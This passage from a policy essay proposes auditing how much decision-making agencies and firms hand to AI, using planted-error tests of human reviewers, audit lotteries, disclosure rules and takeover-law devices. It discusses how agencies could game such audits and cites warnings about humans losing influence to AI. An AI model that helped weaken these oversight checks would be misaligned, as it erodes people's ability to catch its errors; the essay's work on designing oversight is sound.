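The easiest way to avoid the rule is to redescribe the tool. An agency could say that its software no longer proposes decisions and only summarises files. The EU AI Act already exempts some systems that perform only a preparatory task, which gives makers a reason to describe their products that way. An auditor could test the description by giving officials 400 old files, with the tool's summary attached to a random half. If officials refuse 45 per cent of the applications with a summary and 30 per cent of those without one, the summaries are influencing their decisions.

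Counting cases instead of decisions would stop agencies from splitting one decision into several to shrink AI's share. A visa application would count once, as AI-proposed, if software had proposed an answer on any point that could have changed the result. But this would include applications where software only checked the size of the passport photo, so someone would have to keep a list of exceptions and resist requests to lengthen it.

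Some agencies will stay just below a level, as the investors in Weyburn did. An agency that stays under 25 per cent by keeping its officials alert is doing what the rule intends. The problem is an agency that gets there by luck or by choosing which results to report. Suppose AI proposes 40 per cent of decisions and reviewers catch 35 per cent of errors on average, so the true unchecked share is 26 per cent. In a test with 50 planted errors, there is a 38 per cent chance that the reviewers catch 19 or more, which would put the measured share below 25 per cent. An agency that runs the test three times and reports only the best result has a 76 per cent chance of avoiding the review. The auditor should therefore run the tests and count every result.

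A lottery would weaken the incentive to stop just below the threshold. Each year, an agency's chance of an independent review could equal its unchecked share. An agency at 24 per cent would then be reviewed about once every four years on average, and one at 26 per cent only slightly more often, so an agency would gain little by staying at the lower figure. The government would lose some certainty, because an agency at 40 per cent might go several years without a review.

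False alarms will be common if few agencies are in trouble. In a hypothetical group of 200 agencies, ten could not correct a serious failure of their AI in time. The review level catches nine of the ten, along with a fifth of the other 190, so 38 of the 47 reviews find nothing that needs to change. At $100,000 each, the reviews cost $4.7 million, or about $520,000 for each troubled agency caught. A higher level might catch six of the ten and only a tenth of the others, which would cut the cost to $2.5 million but leave four of the ten undetected. Whether the saving justifies missing those agencies depends on what they do. Frequent false alarms are tolerable if they only bring in an auditor, but they would soon discredit a rule that halted the service.

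Testing takes little staff time in a large office. If writing and later withdrawing a planted error takes an hour and reviewing it takes 20 minutes, 200 of them take about 267 hours a year, less than a fifth of one official's time. But an office that decides only 300 appeals a year cannot hide 200 false ones among them. Small offices would have to pool their results or spread the tests over several years, and their figures would still be rough.

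A worse problem is that nobody might read the notices. If the 200 agencies each reported on 20 kinds of decision every quarter, they would produce 16,000 pairs of figures a year. An official who receives them all may soon be as inattentive as Anthropic's testers were. Agencies would send fewer notices if they reported only when a figure crossed a set level.

It also matters who receives the notice. When an investor files a Schedule 13D, the American disclosure form for large stakes, other investors read it within minutes because they can make money from it. Only the people whose claims were refused benefit from learning that a benefits office has stopped checking its rulings. So the office could state in its refusal letters that software proposed the decision and that reviewers caught 25 per cent of errors in the latest test. Claimants' lawyers would certainly read that. Some claimants would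 then appeal against sound decisions, and the office would need people to hear the appeals.

Competitors who don't report are less of a problem for government agencies than for companies. A benefits office has no rival, but an insurer that checks its AI's decisions may lose business to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the countries where people have the least influence may end up with the most powerful economies.

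That argument is stronger against halts than against notices. A company forced to halt or slow down may lose its customers before its rivals face the same requirement. Publishing two figures costs an insurer little, so a country could require it even if no other country did, and could apply the rule to every foreign company that sells insurance there. Schedule 13D similarly applies to investors in American listed companies wherever those investors live.

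AI companies racing one another would therefore need a joint arrangement. A statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on them to negotiate a common framework for pacing development that outsiders could verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* explains that verification is difficult because nuclear weapons inspectors rely on physical measurements, such as the neutrons a warhead emits, and AI has no equivalent that would reveal harmful behaviour in advance. Checking how much work a company delegates should be easier than predicting what its models will do, since evaluators inside the company could inspect its logs and plant errors. But a rival in a country that refused to admit evaluators could still misreport how much it delegates.

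### Who would act on the alarm

Each device from takeover law gives a different person something to do.

| Device | What it contributes | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical threshold | A level that applies however slowly the agency reached it | The agency, by publishing its figures |
| Factual test of control | A check on whether officials reject bad drafts | The auditor |
| Presumption of acting in concert | Tools that run on the same AI model count as one | The supplier, if it wants to show that their errors differ |
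| Counting swaps as a stake | A switch that would let the system act alone counts before anyone uses it | The auditor, by inspecting the settings |
| Board neutrality | No further dependence during a review | The agency's managers |
| Whitewash vote | Consent from people who neither run nor sell the system | A legislative committee or a panel of the people affected |
| Mandatory bid | A way out, in the form of a right to have a person decide | The agency, by keeping enough staff to honour it |
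| Sunset clause | Permission that shrinks unless somebody renews it | The minister or legislature |

The minister is the least reliable check, because refusing to renew the system means longer queues before the next election and a fight with the finance ministry over money. The auditor doesn't face these pressures, but usually can't hire anyone or change a budget. A sensible division of powers would let the auditor impose the freeze, which costs nothing immediately, and leave the lasting decision to someone voters can remove. If the minister renews the delegation against the auditor's advice, the minister should publish the reasons, so that a later minister or an opposition party can hold the government to them.

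In a company, the auditor would report to the board, and the board would make the renewed decision. Shareholders can dismiss directors who ignore a warning, but they may be happy with a system that raises profits while customers bear its mistakes. Decisions that mainly affect outsiders, such as refusing insurance claims, would therefore need a public regulator at the top level. That regulator may well use AI to read the notices it receives. If so, it should test its own staff with planted errors and publish the result.
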